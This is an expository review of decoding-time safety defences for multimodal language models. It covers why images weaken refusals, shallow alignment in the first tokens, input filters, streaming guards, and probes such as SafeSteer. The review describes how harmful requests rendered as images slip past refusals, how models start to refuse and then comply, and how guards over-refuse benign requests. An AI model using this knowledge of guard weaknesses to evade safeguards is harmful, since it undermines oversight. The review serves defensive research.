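# Correcting Harmful Answers During Decoding in Multimodal Language Models

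## How a multimodal model writes an answer, and why images weaken its refusals

A multimodal language model accepts images, and sometimes audio or video, along with text, and answers in text. People use these models to read charts and scanned documents and to ask about photographs. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. The models refuse less reliably when the harmful part of a request is in an image, and much safety research since 2023 has tried to fix this problem.

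Some of the proposed defences act while the model is writing. A model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and engineers call this process decoding. Between one token and the next, extra software can estimate whether the answer is turning harmful, and then pick a different token, alter the numbers inside the model, or go back and rewrite. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, combine two of these moves: their defence chooses tokens by a safety score, and it also shifts the model's internal state when the input seems harmful. (Other, unrelated methods carry the same name.)

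### From a picture and a question to the first token

In an example from *CoCA* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2024), a user sends a picture of a bomb and asks how to make the item.

An input filter can intervene earliest, by blocking the picture or replacing it with a caption before the model receives anything. If the picture gets through, it goes to an image encoder, a network that cuts it into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing what is there. An adapter then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The model represents words as vectors called embeddings, which it takes from a fixed table with one entry per token in its vocabulary. The adapter's output vectors are the same length as text embeddings, but they can fall anywhere in the space between the table's entries.

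LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that safety researchers still use a lot, turns a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 visual tokens (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, *A Matter of Stages*, 2026). The question about the bomb takes fewer than ten tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a different design, in which an adapter merges each two-by-two block of features into one token and a shortcut adds further picture features inside the first three layers of the language model.

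The language model processes the visual and text tokens together in one pass, called the prefill. In each of the model's layers, the vector at every token position is updated with information from earlier positions. The updated vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers (*Where Vision Becomes Text*, 2026). By the last layers, the hidden state at the prompt's final position can contain information from the whole image and question, so it is a natural place to look for signs of harm. A defence can read this hidden state with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose. It can also steer the model, usually by adding a vector to the hidden state to change the rest of the computation.

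The prefill also stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. The model uses these vectors to relate later tokens to earlier ones, and keeping them in a key-value cache means it doesn't have to reprocess the image for each new word. The cache also lets the model restart an answer without reprocessing the prompt. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) had seven models write a few trial tokens in response to text-only prompts, then checked whether those tokens began a refusal. If not, the software discarded them and restarted from the cached prompt. This added only 2.2–4.3% to the median response time on requests that the models did not refuse.

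As Sun and colleagues describe it, the prefill also produces the first token of the answer. A defence that switches on only afterwards has already missed that token, and it matters more than most. To produce it, the model turns the last hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. For token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ,

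$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens turn up more often.

Suppose that only three tokens can follow the bomb question, "To", "I" and "The", with invented logits of 4, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, so the model writes "To" and will probably go on to answer. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws one at random; with *k* = 2, "To" gets 73% and "I" gets 27%. The token "I", which could begin "I'm sorry", is already among the candidates. A defence can make "I" more likely to be chosen by changing the logits before the softmax, or by using something other than the model's own probabilities to choose among the candidates. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang,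 Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats interventions at this last stage as a separate family from rewriting the prompt and from changing hidden states.

The model appends the chosen token to the sequence, computes the token's hidden states using the cache, and begins the next decoding step. A defence can intervene at the same points in every step. Once the model has written about a sentence, a defence can also judge that text, delete it and have the model write it again.

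### Harm in words and harm in pictures

Researchers measure the safety gap with a few standard kinds of input. MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions across 13 harmful scenarios and pairs each question with three kinds of image: a generated picture of the subject, the key words rendered as an image, and both together. The accompanying text contains nothing explicitly harmful. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues also test the harmful question in plain text with a blank image. FigStep, a set of 500 harmful questions, puts the request in the image as typeset words and leaves a neutral instruction in the text.

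The table gives the percentage of harmful answers that Zeng and colleagues recorded on MM-SafetyBench without any part of their defence. The abbreviations are standard in this field.

| Model | Harmful text, blank image (CB) | Generated picture (SD) | Words as image (TYPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.05 | 38.65 | 50.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 10.96 | 23.04 | 11.39 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.52 | 5.69 | 1.98 |

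Newer models give harmful answers much less often overall, but still more often for images than for text. Qwen3-VL does so about eleven times as often for generated pictures as for text, though both rates are so low that the exact ratio is not very informative. The image type that most often produces harmful answers is rendered words for LLaVA and generated pictures for both Qwen models.

A larger experiment in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. It tested ten recent models on 472 harmful intents, combining eight image conditions with three kinds of text query. When the text itself was harmful, the image made little difference to most models, and five refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% with text alone to 76.9% with a harmful image, while adding even a blank image raised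 Qwen3-VL-2B's rate from 85.6% to 95.6%.

In most current models, attaching a picture does not by itself switch off refusals. Refusals weaken when the text is neutral and only the picture conveys the harm. In that condition, the ten models refused between 10% and 93% of harmful pictures, compared with 61% to 100% of images that showed the harmful request as words, and each model refused the words more often. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the pictures and 89.2% of the rendered words. Refusal seems to depend on wording, including wording the model reads from an image, and a picture of a bomb with the question "how to make this item?" contains very little harmful wording.

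### Why refusals learned from text miss pictures

Images weaken refusals partly because developers usually start from a language model that learned to refuse from text examples, and attach vision afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, Qwen Team first trained only the adapter, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. That stage makes pictures intelligible to the language model, but its stated objective doesn't require a harmful picture to trigger the same refusal as a harmful sentence. The later stages, which train all the parts together, can also make the model less safe. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) found that fine-tuning on visual instructions made language models less safe even when the input contained no image.

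Ding and colleagues also tested whether refusals fail because visual embeddings are unlike the inputs used in safety training. That training covers the text embeddings in the model's fixed table, and visual embeddings fall between and outside them. The researchers replaced each visual embedding with the nearest text embedding, measured by the angle between the two vectors. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the share of unsafe answers to a set of harmful image-and-text requests from 46.04% to 39.25%, a drop of about 7 percentage points that the paper reports as "7%". On three other models, the share fell by between 6 and 16 points.

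The result supports the idea but doesn't prove it. Offensive pictures did map to related harmful words, which the language model could then refuse. But the replacement also discards much of what was in the picture, and a model that can't make out the picture will give fewer useful harmful answers for that reason alone. Even with the replacement, LLaVA still gave most of its unsafe answers.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the ability to refuse was missing or present but inactive. They added one sentence to LLaVA-7B's instructions, saying that the assistant cannot provide answers related to illegal activities. On illegal-activity requests with words rendered as an image, harmful answers fell from 52.5% to 36.0%. For generated pictures, a slightly longer reminder lowered the rate only from 28.8% to 26.8%. Gao and colleagues concluded that the safety training carries over to images in a weakened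 form, and they built a defence that amplifies the reminder's effect on the next token.

The pattern also appears in newer models. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct reminder on LLaVA-CoT, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reminder was a sentence stating that the input was harmful and that the model should refuse. It reduced harmful answers from 55.6% to zero when the request was in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the same request was rendered in the image. The comparison is imperfect because the text condition had no image, and LLaVA-CoT skips its usual reasoning mode without one. Still, the model answered about half the visual requests despite an explicit instruction to refuse.

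Refusals of text and refusals of images look quite different inside the models. Li and colleagues searched for individual neurons whose activity drives refusal. For text they found about 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and suppressing them cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. For images they found between zero and nine, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. The contrast also held in models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal, so adding vision late can't be the whole cause. A decoding defence therefore has no compact visual refusal mechanism to strengthen. One way around this is to make the model represent a harmful picture as it would harmful text, so that the text mechanism triggers a refusal.

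### Why the first few tokens settle so much

Refusals tend to open with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful test requests. When they made the base version of the model, which had received no safety training, start its answers with "I cannot fulfill", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 5.4%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a sentence with that opening rarely goes on to fulfil the request.

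The arithmetic of decoding explains why an opening has such reach. The probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x* is a product of steps,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

and the first token appears as a condition in every later factor. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by changing the first few factors and leaving the rest nearly alone. Qi and colleagues compared trained models with their base versions, token by token, along harmful answers, and found that the differences sat mostly at the start. They call this shallow safety alignment. Their explanation is that training rarely shows a model a harmful opening followed by a change of course. People don't write such examples, and a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces one for the training process to penalise. The weakness follows directly: when an answer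 has already begun harmfully, these models mostly carry on.

This makes defence easier, because a method can act on only the first few tokens. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes two earlier text-only methods, SafeDecoding, which guards only the first two tokens, and MOGU, which guards only the first five. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of decoding steps on which their probe acts, up to 20, and found that extra steps added little safety. Howard and colleagues were able to predict refusals even before the model wrote its first word, using a simple classifier trained on the hidden state of the last prompt token. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would not, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

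Random sampling can also change an answer's opening words. At a temperature of 2, it preserved only 91.9% of the refusals that the same seven models gave under greedy search.

An answer that opens safely can still turn harmful. Ding and colleagues started answers with a cautious phrase such as "As an AI assistant," and often saw the model decline at first, then write "However" and supply the harmful content. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled two text models that reason before answering, and found that the vast majority of responses to harmful requests began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal. A defence that checks for "I'm sorry" at the first position would misjudge those refusals. Changing the first token still reduced harm. When Yang and colleagues forced a single safety-related token such as "Safety" at the start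 of the reasoning, harmful answers fell from 37.38% to 4.47% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.20% to 20.13% in the 7-billion one.

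## Choosing between filtering the input, checking the answer and correcting the decoding

To keep a model from explaining a bomb shown in an image, a developer can check the request before the model answers, check the completed answer, or intervene while the model is writing. A later check has more information because it can use the model's own words, but by then the user has either waited for the whole answer or already read part of it. The options also differ in how much access to the model they need and in how a mistake affects someone who asked for nothing harmful.

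### Filters that act before the answer

An image classifier is the simplest filter. SafeCLIP, described in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), provides one with almost no extra computation by using a vector that LLaVA discards. LLaVA's image encoder, CLIP, produces a summary vector for the whole picture as well as patch vectors, but LLaVA uses only the patch vectors. Because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, SafeCLIP can compare the summary vector directly with text. It uses five short descriptions for each of eight categories: neutral, pornography, blood, guns, knives, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and SafeCLIP flags the picture if any category except neutral scores above 0.6.

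Zhao and colleagues tested a method that lets a flagged request through but first puts an instruction in front of the user's question, telling the model to check the image for harmful content and refuse if it finds any. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe toxic pictures, the share of safe responses rose from almost zero to about 67%. The method wrongly flagged 3.2% of neutral pictures, and neutral requests took 7.2% longer.

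This defence relies almost entirely on the classifier to tell harmful pictures from neutral ones. When the same instruction was put in front of every request, LLaVA also refused 86.7% of neutral pictures. The answer can still be unsafe when the classifier is right. In a separate test, SafeCLIP put 97.9% of alcohol pictures in the right category, but only 55.5% of alcohol pictures got a safe response in the main experiment, presumably in part because the model often ignored the instruction. *GuardAlign*, a newer defence that also starts with an image check, tries to prevent this by strengthening the model's attention to the safety instruction throughout the answer.

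An image classifier has no access to the question, so it can't distinguish a threat from a man cooking dinner with a knife. It also depends on its list of categories, and SafeCLIP's list doesn't include bombs. A builder can add a category by writing new descriptions, but increasing the descriptions per category from five to ten lowered average accuracy from 86.4% to 81.1%. This dependence is a worse problem for guards that learn a policy in training. *Towards Policy Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found that existing guards built on vision-language models did well on the policy they were trained on and very poorly on unfamiliar ones.

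HiddenDetect, by Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), uses the question as well as the picture. It reads the hidden state at the prompt's last position after the prefill, and measures how strongly that state points towards words of refusal. Jiang and colleagues compiled a list of 20 tokens, including "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". At each layer *l* they calculate

$$F_l = \cos(h_l W,\ r)$$

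where *h*ₗ is the hidden state, *W* is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its last hidden state into logits, and *r* is a vector with a one for each listed token and a zero for every other token in the vocabulary. A few sample prompts, six harmful and six harmless, show which layers separate the two kinds best. HiddenDetect combines the scores from those layers and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. None of this requires training.

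On LLaVA-1.6, a harmful prompt from MM-SafetyBench scored higher than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. The figure was 84.6% for FigStep's typeset requests. I am cautious about the first number because the harmless prompts came from MM-Vet, a test of ordinary visual skills, and the two sets differ in much more than harm.

 

HiddenDetect only flags potentially unsafe requests, so the developer has to decide how the system should respond to them. If the system refuses every flagged request outright, a user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake gets no answer.

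### When a harmful request gets a harmless answer

Even a perfect input filter would block many requests that the model would have handled safely. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, collected answers to 2,194 harmful requests and had five language models grade them by majority vote. The answers fell into three groups:

| Answer to a harmful request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 578 | 26% |
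| Warning, or general and legal information | 269 | 12% |
| Harmful content | 1,347 | 61% |

A filter that caught every harmful request would therefore have blocked 847 harmless answers. Li and Zhan count all of these as over-refusals, which seems too strict. The user loses very little when a standard refusal replaces the model's own. Losing the 269 cautionary answers matters more, because some of them included information about the law or the risks.

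An input filter adds less when the model already refuses harmful requests well. Qwen3-VL, for instance, rarely gave harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench even without a defence. *Evolving Contextual Safety* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused nearly all the unsafe requests in a newer version of that benchmark and still gave good answers to safe requests with similar pictures. On tests like these, a filter in front of GPT-5 would mostly duplicate its refusals, and any false alarms would make the service worse by blocking safe requests.

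Input filters can also miss harm that appears only in the answer. A picture and a question that are each harmless can combine into a request for dangerous advice, and a filter that checks them separately will flag neither.

Li and Zhan's own defence, OutGuard, checks the answer using the hidden states of its tokens at selected layers. It gives more weight to the tokens that matter most and takes a majority vote among the layers' classifiers. The paper describes this decision as made before the output, but the model must finish writing the answer first because the algorithm needs the states of every answer token. The user need not have seen any of the answer by then.

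With LLaVA-1.6, OutGuard missed 5.5% of harmful answers and blocked 7.5% of harmless ones. On datasets unlike its training data, it blocked 20.8% of harmless answers. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to find a murder of crows, it blocked 58.4%, compared with 74.0% for HiddenDetect. Reading the answer therefore helped, but OutGuard still blocked far too many harmless answers. The training data may be part of the reason, because the benign examples were plain questions about photographs, which provide few examples of harmless answers on alarming subjects.

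### Checks that wait for the whole answer

A developer without access to a model's hidden states can ask the model to check its own answer. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces ECSO, which takes this approach. The model answers as usual and is then prompted to judge whether its answer is harmful. If it says no, the user gets the original answer. If it says yes, the model captions the picture with the user's question in mind, then answers again using the caption instead of the picture, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

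Gou and colleagues had evidence for both parts of the design. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 1,000 of its own answers, half of them unsafe, and it correctly classified over 95% as safe or unsafe. They also tested five models on harmful questions paired with harmless pictures. Four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time when the picture was attached, but all five almost always did so without it.

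The second finding may not hold for current models, since most of the ones Li and colleagues tested refused harmful text about as readily with a picture as without one. Captioning could still help when the harm is in the picture, because it puts that harm into words.

In principle, ECSO's false alarms do fairly little harm, because the user still gets an answer, though from a model that has read only a description of the picture. A description may be enough for a question about a dog in a park, but it will often be inadequate for a dense chart. Zhao and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 10.7% for ECSO on neutral pictures. They also found that it made benign requests 24.6% slower and harmful ones 210% slower, because a harmful request goes through all four steps.

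MLLM-Protector, a 2024 method by Pi and colleagues, uses separate models to judge and rewrite answers. Zeng and colleagues describe a 3-billion-parameter detector that judges the answer and a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites it if necessary. The method doesn't need access to the original model's internals or rely on that model to judge itself. But both parts need training, and if the detector wrongly flags a good answer, a smaller model rewrites it.

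A system can also filter and regenerate its answer several times. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) reports that five rounds of this with a guard called Beaver-Guard-V improved safety by an average of 40.9%. Each extra round means waiting for another complete answer, so this method suits background work better than live chat.

### Guards that stop an answer midway

Streaming guards check the answer while the model is generating it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents one called ResponseGuard, which runs at the end of every sentence. A separate model with 2 billion parameters condenses the request, the picture and the answer so far into one vector. The guard calculates a probability of harm by comparing this vector with two learned reference vectors for safe answers and four for harmful ones. If the probability reaches the threshold, generation stops.

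ResponseGuard reaches a verdict in 68 milliseconds, compared with about 10 seconds for a guard that first writes out its reasoning. That speed makes it practical to check the answer after every sentence. In Na's streaming test, ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of the stops came within the first 7% of the answer.

It also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. Repeated checking makes this hard to avoid. If each check has a probability *q* of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* sentences is

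$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each sentence of a ten-sentence answer is checked once, a false-alarm rate of only 3.3% per check would interrupt about 28.5% of benign answers. This is only a rough guide, because it treats checks on the same answer as independent when they are not.

The number of harmless answers a guard stops for each harmful one depends on how rare harmful answers are. Suppose that 10 answers in every 1,000 would be harmful. At Na's rates, the guard would stop nine or ten of them, along with about 282 of the 990 harmless answers, or roughly 30 harmless answers for each harmful one. Na chose this threshold to stop harmful answers early, and a stricter one would stop fewer answers of both kinds. Images make the problem worse. On benchmarks with images, 67.7% of ResponseGuard's alarms were correct, compared with 81.7% on text.

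*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce false alarms. It builds on Qwen3Guard-Stream, a small guard model that judges every token. Such a guard may block an answer at the word "overdose" even though the rest of the sentence is about prevention. In FreoStream, an unsafe verdict from the guard triggers a verifier, which predicts roughly how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe.

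With GPT-4o as the protected model, average over-refusal fell from 28.4% with the original guard to 7.2%, and successful attacks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. When Wang and colleagues removed the verifier, over-refusal rose to 28.7%, while successful attacks fell slightly further, to 12.0%. The verifier therefore keeps many harmless answers from being blocked but lets through a few harmful ones. The drop in successful attacks comes from a change in how they trained the guard.

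These tests used only text, so they don't show how well the verifier would work on images. The verifier also runs while the protected model continues to write, so the operator must either hold back the new text or risk showing it to the user.

When ResponseGuard or FreoStream raises an alarm, it ends the answer rather than choosing a different next token, so the user is left with a fragment unless the operator adds a refusal or a retry. But both guards work from the text (and, for ResponseGuard, the picture), so they can protect a model whose internals the builder can't access.

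### How different is SafeSteer?

Zeng and colleagues present SafeSteer as an alternative to rewriting inputs or outputs, because it corrects the answer within a single run. After an alarm, the model continues the answer differently, so the user doesn't have to wait for a second answer or see the first one stop abruptly. In their speed test on Qwen2.5-VL, SafeSteer produced tokens about 5% more slowly than the undefended model.

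The contrast is weaker for detection. Zeng and colleagues fit SafeSteer's probe on hidden states from the prefill, using labels for harmful and harmless requests. SafeSteer adds the alignment vector only when it classifies the input as harmful. It therefore contains an input classifier, much as HiddenDetect does, and the two methods differ mainly in what they do after detecting a harmful input. In the proceedings abstract, Zeng and colleagues also refer to the model's ability to recognise harm "at both encoding and decoding stages".

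This matters most for generated pictures. In the prefill states that Zeng and colleagues plotted, harmful pictures lay closer to the harmless requests than harmful text did. The input classifier is therefore most likely to miss the requests that the vector is meant to help with. If it misses one, the model decodes without the vector.

Resampling gives SafeSteer a second chance to correct a harmful answer. It scores the hidden states of candidate tokens, which depend on both the request and the answer so far, and Zeng and colleagues describe no gate that switches it off for harmless inputs. In their plots, harmful answers and refusals were easy to tell apart in the first few steps but harder to tell apart later. So SafeSteer does use information from the output, mostly near the beginning.

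Without a gate, resampling can also affect harmless requests. A false alarm may change only a word, or it may turn a useful answer into a refusal. Either change is hard for the user to notice, because they see only the final answer. To audit the defence, an operator needs to log the tokens it replaced.

Other methods also fit more than one of these categories. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) classifies the request from the logits for the first answer token, so it is an input filter that runs at the first step of decoding. Describing separately what information the detector uses and what the system does after an alarm is more useful than assigning each method to one category. For instance, a developer could use a streaming guard's alarm to trigger a rewrite of the last sentence instead of ending the answer.

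### Making the choice

A builder who can reach the model only through another company's interface can't read its hidden states or choose its tokens. The remaining options are image classifiers, separate guards and methods like ECSO. SafeCLIP's shortcut needs the model's own image encoder, but the builder can run a separate copy of CLIP instead.

For a builder who runs the model, the choice depends on which mistakes are worse. If a single harmful answer could do serious damage, it makes sense to withhold the whole answer until it passes a check, despite the delay. For a general assistant, where nearly all requests are harmless, blocking the answer at every alarm is hard to justify given the false-alarm rates above. Correcting the decoding is attractive there because the answer can continue, provided the builder also tests the correction on harmless requests.

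| Option | What it reads | When it acts | What the user gets after an alarm | Access needed | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (SafeCLIP) | Picture only | Before the prefill | An answer under a safety instruction, often a refusal | Image encoder and prompt | Often an unnecessary refusal |
| Prefill detector (HiddenDetect) | Picture and question | Before the first token | Whatever the builder chooses, usually a refusal | Hidden states | The whole answer, if the builder blocks |
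| Self-check and retry (ECSO) | Request and finished answer | After the whole answer | A new answer based on a caption | Prompts only | Delay and lost visual detail |
| Separate detector and rewriter (MLLM-Protector) | Finished answer | After the whole answer | A rewritten answer | Answer text, plus two extra models | Delay and a possibly worse answer |
| Streaming guard (ResponseGuard, FreoStream) | Request and answer so far; ResponseGuard also reads the picture | After each sentence or token | A cut-off answer | Text stream and a way to stop it | The rest of the answer |
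| Decoding correction (SafeSteer) | Hidden states of the request and candidate tokens | After the prefill and during the first steps | A different continuation | Hidden states, cache and token choice | A changed answer or refusal that is hard to notice |

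## Training a probe to read harm from hidden states

Correcting an answer during decoding requires a signal, at each step, of whether the answer is becoming harmful. SafeSteer gets this signal from a probe with only five trainable parameters, which Zeng and colleagues fitted in about two minutes. The procedure is easy to reproduce, but people can easily misinterpret the probe's score.

### Fitting the probe

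For their pilot experiments, Zeng and colleagues took 200 harmless requests from MM-Vet, which tests ordinary visual skills, and 200 harmful ones from the illegal-activity scenario of MM-SafetyBench. The harmful set has 50 items of each of four subtypes: harmful text with a blank image (CB), generated pictures (SD), rendered words (TYPO) and the last two combined (SDTYPO).

They left the illegal-activity scenario out of their later safety tests, which suggests that the same items train the final probe. But they do use MM-Vet again in the tests, to measure helpfulness.

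Next, the builder runs every request through the prefill and records the final layer's hidden state at the last prompt position, **h**₀. Subtracting the mean of all the recorded states, **m**, centres the data on zero. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which the centred states vary most, and SafeSteer keeps the first four. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *C*, each request shrinks to four numbers, **v**, and a logistic regression turns these into a score:

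$$\mathbf{v} = C^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_0 - \mathbf{m}), \qquad s = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here **w** holds four weights and *b* is an offset. The score *s* can take any value, and the last formula converts it into a probability, although Zeng and colleagues call *s* itself a probability. The conversion never changes the order of scores, so a defence that only ranks tokens can skip it.

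Training chooses **w** and *b* to make the cross-entropy as small as possible. Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Root Defence Strategies*, give this loss for RDS, an earlier text-only defence with the same lead author and the same kind of probe:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

The label *y*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The RDS probe needed only 100 requests of each kind, taken from the dataset from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024).

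Reducing each hidden state to four principal components guards against overfitting. With only 400 examples, a linear classifier on all 4,096 numbers of a Qwen3-VL-8B hidden state could almost certainly separate the two sets perfectly even if the labels were random. A classifier on four components is much less able to do this. But principal component analysis ignores the labels. It keeps the directions in which the states vary most across requests, and those may not be related to harm.

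Multiplying out the formulas gives *s* = **u**·**h** + *c*, where **u** = *C***w** and *c* = *b* − **u**·**m**. The probe is therefore a single direction in the model's hidden space, and scoring any hidden state, from the prompt or the answer, takes one dot product. Getting the hidden state of a token the model has not yet chosen takes far more computation.

### What the probe may have learned instead of harm

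On most text datasets, the RDS probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Zeng, Shang and colleagues tested it on five models, using three datasets it had not seen in training. It scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words, the figure was 83% for Vicuna-13B and 65% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

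The drop fits *False Sense of Security* (2025), which found that probes for malicious input mostly learn superficial patterns, namely how a request is phrased and whether it contains trigger words. In one configuration, accuracy fell from at least 99% on four standard test sets to between 18% and 37% on versions that controlled for those patterns.

SafeSteer's training data allows such shortcuts because it pairs MM-SafetyBench with MM-Vet, as the HiddenDetect test did. A probe could separate the two sets well from picture style alone. The obvious remedy is to match the formats of the harmful and harmless examples. For every typeset request to make a bomb, the training set should include a typeset request to make bread, and it should match generated pictures and blank images in the same way. Harmless questions in XSTest's style would help keep the probe from relying on trigger words.

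### Why a refusal gets the higher score

In the bomb question, the first token could be "To" (the start of the instructions) or "I" (the start of "I'm sorry"). On a scale from harmless to harmful, "To" tends to score lower than "I", even though it begins the harmful answer.

Zeng, Shang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of the first eight answer tokens from five text models. Tokens from answers to harmless requests were almost entirely on the harmless side of the probe's boundary, and so were tokens from answers that complied with harmful requests. Tokens from refusals of harmful requests were nearer the harmful side, and some crossed the boundary. They later saw the same order in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, where tokens from harmful answers got lower scores than tokens from refusals in the first few steps.

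This is probably because the labels describe requests, and the probe never saw an answer during training. Its direction runs from the hidden states that ordinary requests produce to those that harmful requests produce. An apology keeps the model in a state typical of a harmful request, whereas the start of a set of instructions looks much like the start of any helpful answer. A high score therefore seems to indicate that the model represents the request as harmful, not that the token itself is harmful.

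So the defence must prefer high scores. RDS picks the candidate with the highest score, and SafeSteer makes higher-scoring candidates more likely to be sampled. The wording of both papers obscures this. They call the number a "harmful score", and the introduction to RDS describes giving priority to tokens with lower harmfulness. Implementing that description instead of the formula would steer the model towards compliance. Scoring a known refusal and a known harmful answer to the same request is a useful first check of the sign, since the refusal should score higher.

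The same property makes the probe useless for detecting harm while the model is answering. An answer that is well into bomb-making instructions can get a score similar to a recipe's. Zeng, Shang and colleagues report that the probe is bad at classifying individual tokens as harmful or harmless. They use the difference in scores between possible continuations of the same harmful request.

The evidence for that difference is weaker than it looks in the plots. In the RDS pilot, each model answered each of the 100 harmful requests once. Vicuna-7B complied with five, Llama-3-8B with nine, and the other three models with none, so the comparison between compliance and refusal rests on 14 harmful answers from two models. SafeSteer extends the comparison to multimodal models, but it also presents plots instead of error rates, and the two papers share some authors.

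If a model refuses nearly every harmful request in the training set and answers nearly every harmless one, a probe can't distinguish a request's harmfulness from the model's upcoming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a separate direction for each in the hidden states. Pushing the states along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm.

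Whether a probe detects harm or an approaching refusal hardly matters for ranking candidate tokens, since both signals favour the refusal. It matters a great deal for a gate, because a probe that mainly detects an approaching refusal will work worst on the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones that need a defence. Adding harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses to the training set can help separate the two signals. This wouldn't fix everything, because *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts to write.

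### Where the signal is strongest

Zeng and colleagues compared a middle layer, a deeper layer and the final layer of each Qwen model. Harmful and harmless cases separated more clearly in deeper layers, so they chose the final layer. They suggest that later layers contain richer information about meaning.

Other measurements favour late layers over early ones, but not the last layer in particular. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a streaming detector for text at layers 9, 18 and 27 of two 8-billion-parameter models. Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, by roughly 20 points. Layer 27 did about as well as layer 18. *ADTGuard*, which learns which layers to use in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, took 73% of its readings from layers 20 to 22. Since a linear probe takes little compute to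 fit, it makes sense to fit one at every layer and compare them on fresh data.

The signal also depends on the step. In SafeSteer's plots, the separation is clear at steps 0 to 3 and then fades towards the end of the answer, as one would expect if the score tracks refusal or recognition. RDS checks every token rather than relying on one early reading, because Zeng, Shang and colleagues saw models refuse first and then answer anyway.

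Harmful pictures lie nearer the harmless requests than harmful text does, but the plots can't show how much nearer. Zeng and colleagues drew them with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but can distort the distances between clusters. Comparing the raw scores of the CB and SD items would show this. The comparison is worth making anyway, because a single accuracy figure for all four subtypes can be high even when the probe misses many of the harmful pictures.

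### Detectors that follow the whole answer

Catching an answer that turns harmful partway through requires a detector trained on answers, but datasets usually record only whether an answer as a whole is harmful. Marking the exact word where the harm begins is slow and expensive. Labelling every token of a harmful answer as harmful trains the detector to flag harmless openings, while labelling only the last token trains it to be accurate at the end, when the user has already read everything.

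*Kelp*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), handles this with an assumption about how harmful answers develop. During training, the first ten tokens of every answer count as harmless, and the last ten take the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, the loss penalises abrupt changes in the predicted risk and any fall in it. The printed formula for the last penalty appears to have its sign reversed, so that it punishes rises. A working version is

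$$L_{\text{mono}} = \operatorname{mean}_t\,\max(p_{t-1}-p_t,\ 0)$$

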